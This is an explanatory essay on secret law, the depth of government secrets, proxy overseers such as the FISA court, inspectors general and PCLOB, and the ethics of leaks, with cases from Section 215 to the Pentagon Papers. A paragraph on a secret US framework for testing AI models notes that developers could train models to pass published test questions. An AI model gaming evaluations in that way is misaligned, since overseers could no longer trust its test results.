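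This does not settle whether officials may have hidden rules. A secret rule can keep a passenger off a plane whether or not it deserves to be called law. Fuller accepted that governments must sometimes bow to "grim necessity". According to *The Many Faces of Secrecy*, his example was research into a new weapon, which brings to mind the wartime atomic bomb project.

A more practical argument is that people cannot contest a rule they do not know. For years the US government said only that it put people on its terrorist watch lists on "reasonable suspicion", without saying what it had to suspect them of. In a case that Manes describes, an FBI agent misunderstood a form and put a Stanford graduate student on the list of people forbidden to fly. She sued, the government fought the case, and the mistake came to light only at a trial eight years later. Publishing the criteria would have told her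 what she had to disprove, though it would not have prevented the agent's mistake.

People cannot vote on a hidden rule. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the law against torture did not forbid waterboarding. No one campaigned against this reading, because outsiders did not know about it. Secrecy also kept the advice from lawyers who might have found its mistakes. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the office in 2003, thought the opinions on torture were so badly reasoned that he withdrew them.

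Secret operations can escape challenge in the same way, but Goitein argues that secret law is worse because it usually lasts longer and covers more cases. A badly planned raid may be over by morning, while a bad reading of the torture law can govern every interrogation until someone with authority withdraws it.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz, whom Goitein quotes, adds an objection to secret law that applies even to people the law will never affect. He thinks citizens learn from the law what their community stands for. A woman who will never meet an interrogator still has an interest in whether her country permits torture, and if the answer is secret, she cannot know whether she agrees with her own state. This harm is harder to demonstrate than a missed flight, and a government that secretly broke its published laws would cause it too. Goitein replies that officials rarely run a programme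 that violates published law without first obtaining a secret legal opinion that permits it.

Defenders of secret law answer that publishing rules can tip off their targets. The danger is real for very detailed rules, such as an instruction to inspect only lorries that arrive after midnight. But Goitein points out that the American laws on wiretapping are public, and criminals still use telephones. Legal opinions that mention sensitive facts are harder to publish, although their authors can keep the facts separate from the reasoning if they know from the start that the public will read the reasoning.

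### MacIntosh's case for hidden laws

In *Logically Private Laws*, MacIntosh (2018) defends some secret legislation. He calls a law logically private if it can exist, work and do good only while few people know about it. If the public knew, terrorists would evade the law, and voters would lose their nerve and repeal it, even though it was in their interest. His examples include spying on citizens and torturing enemies, but also gentler measures. A president might secretly spend a fortune on schooling and therapy for the country's enemies because voters would insist on revenge.

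MacIntosh answers the claim that laws must give fair warning by arguing that some laws work by instructing officials, not by deterring anyone. He draws on the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, who separated rules for the public from rules for judges. The public rule might be "do not steal", while judges also follow a rule to be lenient with people who stole from need. If everyone knew about the leniency, more people might steal.

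MacIntosh uses the story of Ulysses to argue that hidden laws can be democratic. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. MacIntosh thinks a nation that has just been attacked may likewise want its president to do whatever is necessary, knowing that its resolve will fade. Keeping the measures secret would then carry out the people's will. He concedes that Americans never explicitly asked for this after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but he thinks they authorised it by accepting a constitution that arguably lets the president do what he judges necessary to defend them.

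Ulysses, however, chose the ropes himself and knew what they would do. A voter who accepts a general power of defence has not agreed to torture, any more than a patient who consents to treatment has agreed to an amputation. The argument also assumes that the public sees clearly just after an attack and loses resolve later. Yet MacIntosh himself says that people tend to overreact to sudden disasters and judge them more proportionately afterwards. If so, the public's later objections may be wiser, and secrecy prevents them from correcting the earlier overreaction.

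He does not want secret laws to last forever, and relies on leaders to review them, committees to oversee them and elections to replace bad leaders. But voters cannot punish a president for a law they have never heard of, and the leaders who review it may be the ones its disclosure would embarrass. Dan-Cohen's lenient judges are a better case for secrecy, since the hidden rule helps the defendant. Even in that case, a hungry thief whose judge ignored the rule would not know he had grounds for appeal.

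Useful programmes can continue after the public learns of them. After the press exposed President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping programme, Congress put it into public law, and officials went on praising its results.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, compares secrets by how well they are hidden, whatever they conceal. An agency's withheld photographs of prisoners are a shallow secret if people know the agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if nobody outside suspects they exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988, mainly for private dealings such as contracts, and Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later applied it to governments.

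Pozen thinks dividing secrets into deep and shallow is too crude for a government, where the same secret may be deep to voters, shallow to a few senators and known to a spy. He therefore measures depth in four ways. His main example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister.

| Measure | The plot is a deeper secret if | It is a shallower secret if |
|---|---|---|
| How many people know | Only a few officials know | Dozens of officials know |
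| Which people know | All of them work for the CIA or the White House | Justice Department lawyers know too |
| How much they know | Outsiders suspect nothing | A newspaper reports a covert plan against an unnamed leader |
| When they know | Outsiders first hear of it decades later | Outsiders hear of it while someone can still stop it |

Who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. Fifty CIA officers with similar training may all keep quiet about an assassination plan, while two government lawyers may object that it is illegal and take their objection to other officials. Newspaper readers who learn of the plan but not the target can still compare notes, guess and demand answers.

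Outsiders have no reason to look for a deep secret, because they do not suspect that it exists. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that it is hard to request a record that you do not know exists. Deep secrets also prevent second-order publicity, the open debate about which kinds of secret officials may keep. A legislature can set a time limit for hiding informants' names because its members know that the police use informants, but it cannot set one for a practice that its members have never imagined.

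An official might reply that the public has approved "covert action", and that this includes the assassination. Pozen acknowledges the difficulty, which resembles the problem of how general to make a maxim in Kant's test. Hardly any secret is deep if it is described broadly enough, since everyone knows that governments do some things in secret to protect their countries. He offers no formula for choosing how much detail to include, but suggests asking what people had notice of and could reasonably have expected. By that standard, public approval of covert action does not make an assassination plot a shallow secret.

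### The meaning of "relevant"

The American government's collection of telephone records shows how a debate can go wrong when the law is public but its meaning is secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order to hand over business records that were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The court sits in secret and at that time almost always heard only the government's side.

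In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that telephone companies were voluntarily giving the National Security Agency (NSA) records of domestic calls. According to Manes, the companies then insisted on a court order. The court granted one that month, under section 215. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

Hardly any of these calls had anything to do with terrorism. The court secretly interpreted the law to let the government collect a vast number of irrelevant records if it thought relevant ones were among them. By the same reasoning, a detective looking for one receipt could take every receipt in the country. The court did not explain its reasoning in a full written opinion until 2013, seven years after it first approved the collection.

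Section 215 was due to expire in 2010 and again in 2011, and each time Congress renewed it. Before the votes, the executive branch prepared classified papers describing the collection, which members could read only in secure rooms. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass the paper on to other members, so some representatives voted without a chance to read it. Members who knew about the collection could not tell their constituents. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had interpreted the law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or at least "not wittingly".

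Civil liberties groups lobbied hard over both renewals. They knew the court's reading was secret and tried to guess it, but guessed wrong. Most feared that the FBI would use the section to see what people borrowed from libraries, and it became known as the "library records" provision. Manes finds it hard to imagine a more misguided campaign, though he does not blame the campaigners.

He also says that the court's reading was not truly a deep secret, because everyone understood that the law's application was uncertain. On Pozen's measures the result is mixed. Several kinds of officials knew of the reading, including judges and legislators, and the public knew that the court issued secret rulings and had notice of a secret interpretation of this law. But hardly anyone outside government suspected that "relevant" could cover everybody's calls, so the public debated the wrong question both times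 it had a chance to debate the law.

In June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The leak let outside experts examine the programme. Computer scientists showed that the rules probably let analysts see the calling histories of millions of people, although the agency had reasonable suspicion about only a few thousand numbers. Analysts could follow up to three links from a suspicious number. If each number had been in touch with 40 new ones, one suspicious number would lead to 40 others at the first link, 1,600 at the second and 64,000 at the third.

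In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorised the collection. The judges called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government argued that Congress had approved the secret reading by renewing the law, but the judges said legislators could not approve an interpretation that many of them, and the whole public, did not know about. They did not decide whether the programme violated the constitution.

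The section lapsed for two days that June before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. Telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to ask for those connected with a specific search term. The act also requires the government to publish the surveillance court's significant opinions, if necessary in redacted or summarised form. Goitein credits the change to disclosure, which let the public express its opposition. The section's expiry date also helped, because it forced Congress to vote. The reform came two years after the leak. The administration said the new, public rules would give it the tools it needed, which makes it hard to believe that the old ones had to be secret. The NSA stopped using even the narrower programme in 2019.

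### Boat strikes and AI tests

In the telephone case the government hid both the programme and its legal basis. On 2 September 2025 the American military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the government said was carrying drugs, and President Donald Trump announced the strike himself, with a video. Many more strikes followed, and the campaign had killed over 100 people by the end of 2025. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion that the strikes were lawful, but the government withheld it from the public. Some members of Congress read it in a secure room in November 2025. The next month the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain it.

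The usual excuse for secret law is weak here, because publishing the opinion could not reveal strikes that the president had already announced. The government could black out any parts that discuss intelligence about particular gangs. The administration has told Congress that the country is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, so the public knows the conclusion but not the argument for it. Critics reply that drug smuggling is a crime and that the authorities should arrest smugglers. They cannot tell how the opinion deals with that objection, or what limits, if any, it sets on who may be killed.

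The announcements also left out that a second strike on the first boat had killed two survivors. The news site *The Intercept* reported on 10 September 2025 that a follow-up attack had killed survivors, but the story became widely known only in late November, when the *Washington Post* reported it. A video of an explosion does not show whether the rules allow soldiers to attack shipwrecked people.

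The opinion is a shallow secret, so journalists can ask for it and judges can rule on the request. The American government's framework for testing AI models before their release is also a shallow secret. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before the public, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make the developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the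 framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

The framework can be secret law in Manes's sense even if it is called voluntary, because that depends on whether officials treat its rules as binding. The government could easily defend keeping some details secret, since developers could train their models to pass published test questions, and a description of a dangerous result might help someone repeat it. But it could still publish which models it tests, what kinds of danger it looks for and what happens to a model that fails. Unless it publishes these rules, a developer whose model is held back cannot easily show that officials treated a rival more gently, and the public cannot tell whether officials are guarding against a danger or doing someone a favour.

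## Overseers who see secrets on the public's behalf

The public could not read the legal opinion on the boat strikes or the surveillance court's interpretation of "relevant", but some members of Congress could. Many defenders of official secrecy rely on such people. They argue that the public can send a proxy overseer, a person or body it trusts, to inspect secret conduct and report whatever is safe to tell.

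Police who want to read a suspect's letters cannot ask the public's permission without warning him, but they can ask a judge. Without naming him, she can report at the end of the year that she refused 12 of 300 requests and caught the police exaggerating in five. Such overseers matter most when the victims don't notice the abuse. A driver whom an officer hits will probably complain, but a man whose letters the police copy and reseal doesn't know he has a complaint, so an overseer has to check without waiting for one.

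The drawback is that the judge is one more official whom somebody has to watch, and most of her work is secret too.

### How the main kinds work

| Overseer | What it can see | Who can remove it | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | The files and staff of one department | The president, after giving Congress notice and reasons | Reports without classified details |
| US congressional intelligence committee | Whatever agencies supply or it can extract by subpoena | Voters and party leaders | Reports, usually after the agencies have cut secrets |
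| US surveillance court | The government's applications | Its judges serve fixed terms of seven years | Significant opinions, with secrets blacked out |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrants, and the agencies' systems and staff | In most cases, only a vote of both Houses of Parliament | An annual report, from which the prime minister may cut secrets |
| Press | Open records, and whatever insiders reveal | Owners | Most of what it learns |

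Congressional committees can demand documents, but first they need to know what to ask for. The CIA began its brutal interrogations of terrorism suspects in 2002 and did not brief the full Senate intelligence committee on them until September 2006, a few hours before President Bush announced the programme. The committee's staff later reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, while the full report of some 6,700 pages stayed classified. The committee concluded that the agency had misled Congress and the White House about how harsh and how useful the interrogations were.

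Legislators may also be unable to tell the public what they learn, as happened to Senator Wyden with the telephone records. In Britain the prime minister decides when Parliament's intelligence committee can publish. Boris Johnson had its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public first read it in July 2020, after a general election.

Reporters are proxies without clearance. No minister can dismiss them, but they depend on insiders who are willing to talk.

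Even an overseer with good access and a secure job may stop wanting to find misconduct. Inspectors who spend years among intelligence officers can come to see threats as the officers do. They may also hope to work for the agency one day, and they need its goodwill to get documents quickly. This problem, called capture, is hard to detect because a captured overseer publishes the same clean reports as an honest overseer of an agency that follows the rules.

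### What the surveillance court missed

In October 2016 the FBI asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor Carter Page, an American who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The FBI suspected him of working with Russia. The court agreed, and renewed the order three times in 2017. Senior Justice Department officials had approved every application.

Only the government appears before this court in such cases. An ordinary judge who approves a wiretap also hears only one side, but the target may be able to challenge the order later at trial. The Justice Department's inspector general told senators that orders like the one against Page had not faced that kind of challenge (Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

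Michael Horowitz's office examined over a million documents and conducted more than 170 interviews. It found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. The FBI had not told the court that another US agency had approved Page as a contact from 2008 to 2013, or that he had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British spy. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI good reason to doubt those reports, but the FBI left this out of all three renewals.

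The judges could hardly have discovered these omissions by reading more carefully, because the missing facts were in the government's files. Horowitz found no evidence that the agents who prepared the applications meant to mislead anyone, but he found their explanations unsatisfactory. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's link with the other agency.

The court answered with a rare public order. EPIC's *Intelligence Court Rebukes FBI* (2019) quotes the presiding judge, Rosemary Collyer, as writing that the FBI's conduct called into question whether its other applications were reliable. The Justice Department then conceded that at least the last two orders against Page had been invalid.

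The inspector general's review also had limits. According to DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), two witnesses refused interviews and his office could not compel them. The office did not assess what other agencies had done or second-guess judgement calls that complied with the rules. A critic could therefore accept every finding and still think the FBI had made bad decisions. The blog emptywheel's *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019) agrees that the applications contained significant errors, but argues that the inspector general made the same kinds of error in his own report, an argument outsiders could make only because he had published the report.

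### Twenty-nine other applications

Page's case might have been a fluke, so Horowitz's office looked at others. It could check them against files kept under the "Woods Procedures", which the FBI adopted after the court complained in 2000 about errors in 75 applications. The procedures require an agent to keep a file supporting every factual statement in an application. If an agent writes that a suspect flew to Istanbul on 3 May, the file should contain something like the airline's record. A supervisor then has to check the file and sign a form.

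The inspector general chose 29 applications from more than 700 that eight FBI field offices had made. The FBI could not find the files for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, averaging 20 each, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020). If the sample had been random, finding problems in all 25 available applications would have been strong evidence that at least nine in ten applications had some.

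It is less clear how bad the problems were. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) reports that the Justice Department eventually admitted 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four of them material. In another 209 instances, the file lacked support for a statement, but the FBI later found support elsewhere. The typical error was probably minor. But the department that had submitted the applications also decided which errors were material, and the inspector general made no judgement of his own.

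The audit also found that 183 of more than 7,000 files were missing or incomplete. The FBI and the Justice Department had been running their own accuracy reviews for years, but DOJ OIG concluded that neither had used them to their full potential. The court had noticed the problem in 2000 and obtained a sensible remedy, but it had no inspectors to check whether agents were following it.

### A correction at MI5

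Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, approves the most intrusive warrants along with his fellow commissioners. His inspectors visit the agencies to see what happens to the material collected under those warrants.

In February 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, about serious problems with a computer system that held intercepted data. The law limits how widely MI5 may copy such data and how long it may keep it, and MI5 could not show that it was obeying these limits. Fulford sent in inspectors, and in April he concluded that MI5 had undoubtedly broken the law and that its earlier assurances to the commissioners did not match what it had known at the time. He put the system under what he called "special measures", which meant that MI5 could get more warrants only if it satisfied the commissioners that it was fixing the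 faults, and MI5 changed its practices.

Fulford had leverage because MI5 constantly needed new warrants. But he learned of the problem from MI5, and earlier inspections had not uncovered it. The public heard only a vague ministerial statement in May, and a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty brought out the details in June. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had been holding some data unlawfully since late 2014, more than four years before Fulford stepped in.

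### Dismissing the overseers

On 24 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. That September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. The notice rule therefore does little to protect an inspector whom a president is determined to remove. It mainly makes the president explain himself. This is a form of publicity, and it restrains him only if Congress or the voters object to his explanation.

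Trump also removed three Democrats from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and can see classified material. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. One Republican, Beth Williams, remained. Two of the former members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, went to court, and the case has gone back and forth:

- In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their removal unlawful. He wrote that an unlimited power of dismissal would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).
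- In July an appeals court suspended his ruling (D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025)).
- In October it paused the case until the Supreme Court had decided a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025)).
- In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse (2026), in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*).

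The board's case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the former members. Days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that the same court was weighing removals at two small boards in light of the June ruling. That ruling makes it harder for the former members to win. It bears less directly on the inspectors general, because the law they rely on requires a president to give notice and reasons but does not limit what the reasons can be.

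Overseers depend on the people they oversee for information. In 2013, Walton, then presiding judge of the surveillance court, said that the court was forced to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it.

A president can also disable the board without dismissing anyone. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes an earlier period when empty seats left the board without a quorum. LeBlanc says in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that a single member can speak for herself but cannot issue the board's reports or guidance. Williams replied in a speech that the full board had prepared for this in October 2024 with a policy that lets the professional staff keep publishing as long as one member remains.

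The staff did so in April 2026, shortly before a major surveillance power was due to expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes their communications with Americans, and the FBI can search the results for an American's name. In 2023 a divided board called for new limits on such searches. The White House rejected the limits as "operationally unworkable", as Tucker reported for the Associated Press. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) was much more favorable to the program. The staff found that the FBI was mostly following the rules, and they worried that agents might now be searching too little.

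Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who called the board's report "a BethCLOB report", after Beth Williams. She had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. But a full board had approved the project in December 2024, and Congress had tightened the rules on searches since the critical report of 2023, so a fair-minded board might have reached a similar conclusion. Most readers cannot check this because the evidence is classified. The dismissals therefore damaged the report's credibility, whether or not they changed its contents.

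### Telling a good overseer from a captured one

Suppose people think their inspector is equally likely to be honest or captured. They expect an honest inspector to report a serious fault in six years out of ten, and a captured one in only one year out of ten. After a year with no reported fault, the chance that the inspector is captured rises to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 69%

After a year with a serious fault, the chance that the inspector is honest rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. But these calculations assume that the agency often misbehaves. If it rarely does, an honest inspector will also find a serious fault in one year out of ten, and a clean report is no evidence of whether he is honest. To judge the inspector, the public would first have to know how well the agency behaves, which is what it wanted him to find out. A clever captured inspector will also publish a few harmless criticisms.

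One proposed answer is to have rival overseers, so that each can expose what the others miss. In 2019 the inspector general exposed what the surveillance court had missed. When senators accused the CIA of searching computers their staff were using for the interrogation inquiry, the agency's director denied it, but its own inspector general found in 2014 that five employees had improperly gained access.

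Rival overseers help most when they have separate sources. If three overseers work independently and each has a 30% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or under 3%. If they all read the same misleading file, the chance may be close to 30%. PCLOB's staff supported their view of FBI searches by citing the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general, who had both seen improvement in 2025. But in the sentence that PCLOB quotes, the inspector general based his conclusion on oversight reports by the FBI and the Justice Department. The agreement is still evidence, but weaker evidence than three separate inspections would provide.

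Congress lets the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and since 2024 these lawyers have had to take part in the yearly review of the Section 702 programme. They can dispute the government's reading of the law, but they would struggle to find an omission like those in Page's case unless they could search the FBI's files.

Delayed publication lets the public check the overseer's work. If a court released its files after ten years, historians could see which warrants the judges should have refused, so a judge who cares about his reputation would have reason to be careful now. But publication would come too late for the person under surveillance, and a captured overseer may have retired by then. The records must also survive, and the FBI's 183 missing or incomplete files suggest that some will not.

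Governments already publish counts of refusals, but these are easy to misread. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the surveillance court refused 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 refusals in the roughly 40 years before Trump took office. Much of the apparent increase in strictness may come from the method of counting. The Justice Department counts only final applications, while the courts' administrators count proposed ones, including some that the government abandons once it learns that the judges are unhappy. Even in 2017, the court approved all three renewals of the order against Page.

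Counts of errors and searches have similar problems. The FBI's searches for Americans' information under Section 702 fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 total was 87% lower than in 2023 but, as Nextgov noted, 34% higher than in 2024. Searches about sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 to 839 between 2024 and 2025. Each side can cite the figure that suits it, and none of these figures measures how many searches the FBI had good reason to make. PCLOB also reports that 98.5% of the searches between April and November 2024 followed the rules, but this figure depends on auditors recognising violations.

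An error count is more convincing when a second overseer rechecks a sample of the first one's decisions against the original files and publishes the result. The audit of the 29 applications came close to this, and the public learned more about the court's work from it than from forty years of refusal counts. A random sample would have been better, since nobody could then suspect the inspector of choosing easy cases. But an inspector must be able to report bad news without losing his job, and since January 2025 American inspectors general have had good reason to doubt that they can.

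## Leaks as a remedy for wrongful secrecy

Inspectors and judges can examine secret files, but other officials usually decide how much of what the inspectors and judges find reaches the public. In 2016 the FBI published records of its investigation of Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for president, "in the interest of transparency". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the same openness about the bankers whom the FBI had not recommended for prosecution after the 2008 financial crisis. Bruno points out that the FBI's appeal to transparency did not explain why Clinton's files should be public but the bankers' should not. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, American rules allow officials to classify a document even if publishing it would plainly do more good than harm.

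Officials who control disclosure can withhold evidence of their own misconduct. On this view, publicity can check wrongdoing only if insiders can disclose it without permission.

### Plants, leaks and official channels

Some secrets reach newspapers with official approval. A defence minister may tell an aide to give a reporter a flattering account of a secret raid, on condition that the reporter doesn't name the aide. Journalists call this authorised disclosure a plant, and an unauthorised one a leak. Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, coined the word "pleak" for the many disclosures in between, which nobody has clearly approved or forbidden. For example, the aide might add a detail that he thinks the minister would like people to know.

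Whistleblowers accuse someone of wrongdoing, and they can do so without leaking. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas 2015) gives the example of Joseph Darby, an army reservist who told army investigators about the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, first protested twice through official channels about the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. When this failed, he told the press, and the government ended the study in 1972. Leakers can have worse motives than whistleblowers do. Officials under President George W. Bush tried to discredit Valerie Plame's husband, who had disputed a claim about Iraqi weapons, by revealing that she worked for the CIA.

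### Sagar's dilemma

The political theorist Rahul Sagar set out the central problem in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). A citizen may accept that her government needs secrets but wonder whether it is using them to hide abuse. She can find out only by seeing the secrets, but once everyone sees them, they can no longer serve any legitimate purpose. She therefore cannot judge whether a disclosure is warranted until somebody has made it.

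Sagar (2015), in *Against Moral Absolutism*, doubts that overseers solve this problem, because they depend on the executive for expertise as well as information, and citizens cannot check their work. He concludes that society has to rely on leaks, although he doesn't celebrate this. Aftergood (2014), in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review named after the book, gives Sagar's five conditions for a justified leak:

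1. It reveals an abuse of public authority.
2. The evidence is clear and convincing.
3. It does not threaten public safety disproportionately.
4. It discloses as little as possible.
5. The leaker gives her name, unless the wrongdoing is gross.

Sagar would keep leaking illegal even when it meets these conditions, because he thinks no single official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, considers Sagar's recommendations too impractical and too restrictive. The fifth condition does fit badly with the criminal penalty, because a conscientious leaker who gives her name is easy to prosecute, while a malicious one who stays anonymous may escape.

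Aftergood thinks Sagar gives up on official remedies too soon. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the executive branch fully overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41%. Officials can evidently correct one another's excessive secrecy. But the panel can do little about deep secrets, because outsiders don't know there is anything to appeal.

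### An unelected judge

Delmas agrees that leaking classified information is ordinarily wrong in a democracy. She calls it "political vigilantism" because the leaker violates a legitimate state's limits on access to its secrets in order to challenge how the state uses its power. But she denies that breaking a promise of secrecy is enough to make leaking wrong, since nobody has to keep a promise to conceal a murder. She also sees no reason to regret that the public loses trust in institutions that did not deserve it.

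Delmas would generally accept a leak on three conditions. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a programme the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker must have tried lawful channels first, unless there is reason to think they would not work. The leaker must also take serious precautions against harm, for example by removing the names of undercover agents.

Her first condition is broader than Sagar's because she would sometimes allow an official to reveal a lawful programme. Sagar requires an abuse of authority, which he defines in his 2015 essay as a violation of law.

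The usual objection to both writers is that a leaker is unelected and decides after seeing only part of the evidence. Suppose a clerk in an interior ministry notices monthly payments to a known smuggler and concludes that someone is taking a share. In fact the smuggler is a police informant, and his gang kills him after the clerk tells a newspaper. Sagar adds that a leak can take a choice away from the public. Voters might decide, after a debate, that they want their spies to listen to German leaders, but the leak would already have alerted the Germans.

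Delmas replies that past leaks mostly filled obvious gaps in what the public knew, and that the risks almost disappear if leakers meet her other two conditions. This is too optimistic, because the clerk could complain to his superiors, hear nothing, edit the documents carefully and still get the informant killed. A better reply is that an official who keeps quiet is also unelected and deciding with partial knowledge, and if he is wrong, the public may never learn of the mistake. Newspapers can also reduce the risk by asking the government for its side before they print, which Sagar thinks they have a duty to do when they publish intelligence about communications. The ministry could then tell the editor in confidence who the smuggler was.

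### Why governments put up with leaks

Presidents denounce leaks but have seldom punished them. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under Barack Obama. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies referred an average of 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department, which investigated about one in seven. Pozen puts the historical rate of indictment below 0.3%, even counting only leaks that agencies referred or officials documented publicly.

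The risk of prosecution varies widely. Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden each handed over thousands of pages, and all faced charges. Senior officials rarely need to supply documents because reporters believe what they say, and Pozen knows of no senior official accused of a leak on that scale. The low average risk is therefore little reassurance to a junior employee with proof of a crime.

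The common explanation for why so few leakers are punished is that they are hard to catch and harder to prosecute without revealing more secrets. Pozen answers that the government made little effort to do either. Agencies reported only a small fraction of leaks, and the Justice Department rarely used its best tool, subpoenaing reporters to testify. He argues that the executive tolerated leaks because it benefited from them. Unnamed officials could describe the CIA's drone strikes, for example, without the government having to acknowledge them. These authorized disclosures, called plants, work better if readers cannot tell them from real leaks. If the government punished every real leak, people would know that any disclosure it left unpunished was a plant.

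In *Creaky Leviathan*, Sagar (2013) doubts that tolerating leaks does much to hide who is behind a story, since informed readers can ask whom it helps. Senator John McCain and others had little trouble attributing the drone stories to the White House. Sagar thinks that legal limits, technology and fear of the press keep the government from cracking down on leaks. If it routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to publishers abroad.

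Both theories predict few prosecutions, so we can't tell which is right from the number of prosecutions alone. If Pozen is right, though, much of what the public learns from unnamed sources is information that suits the officials the public is supposed to judge.

### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, ordered a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. The 7,000-page study showed that several administrations had misled the public about the war. In April 1965, for example, President Lyndon Johnson approved a more active combat role for the marines in South Vietnam and told officials to avoid publicity about it. Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study, copied it and offered it to senators, who would not release it. He then gave it to the *New York Times*, but held back four volumes about diplomacy because, as Pozen notes, he feared that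 releasing them would do significant harm.

The *Times* began publishing on 13 June 1971. The government obtained a temporary court order halting publication, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a ban. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The ruling did not settle whether the government could prosecute a newspaper after publication, and it did not protect Ellsberg. *Outlawing Leaks* describes the result as an equilibrium in which the government could prevent leaks but could not prevent the press from publishing what had leaked.

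Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. In May 1973 the trial judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct, so no jury decided whether his leak was a crime. Men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and the government had failed to produce records of wiretaps that had picked up his conversations.

The papers had little direct effect on the war. American troops had been leaving Vietnam since 1969, and most Americans already thought the war a mistake. The study ended before President Richard Nixon took office, so voters could no longer dismiss most of the people it exposed. Nixon bombed North Vietnam heavily in 1972 and won re-election that November by a landslide. The leak hurt him indirectly, because he set up a unit to stop further leaks, and it carried out the burglary at the psychiatrist's office. Two of its members then organised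 the Watergate break-in, which led to the scandal that ended his presidency in 1974. The government had warned that publication would endanger soldiers, but according to Delmas no evidence ever confirmed this.

### Judging Snowden

Snowden's leak revealed the bulk collection of telephone records and many methods of spying abroad. Sagar thinks the leak was unjustified, partly because it exposed no abuse. All three branches of government had approved the programmes.

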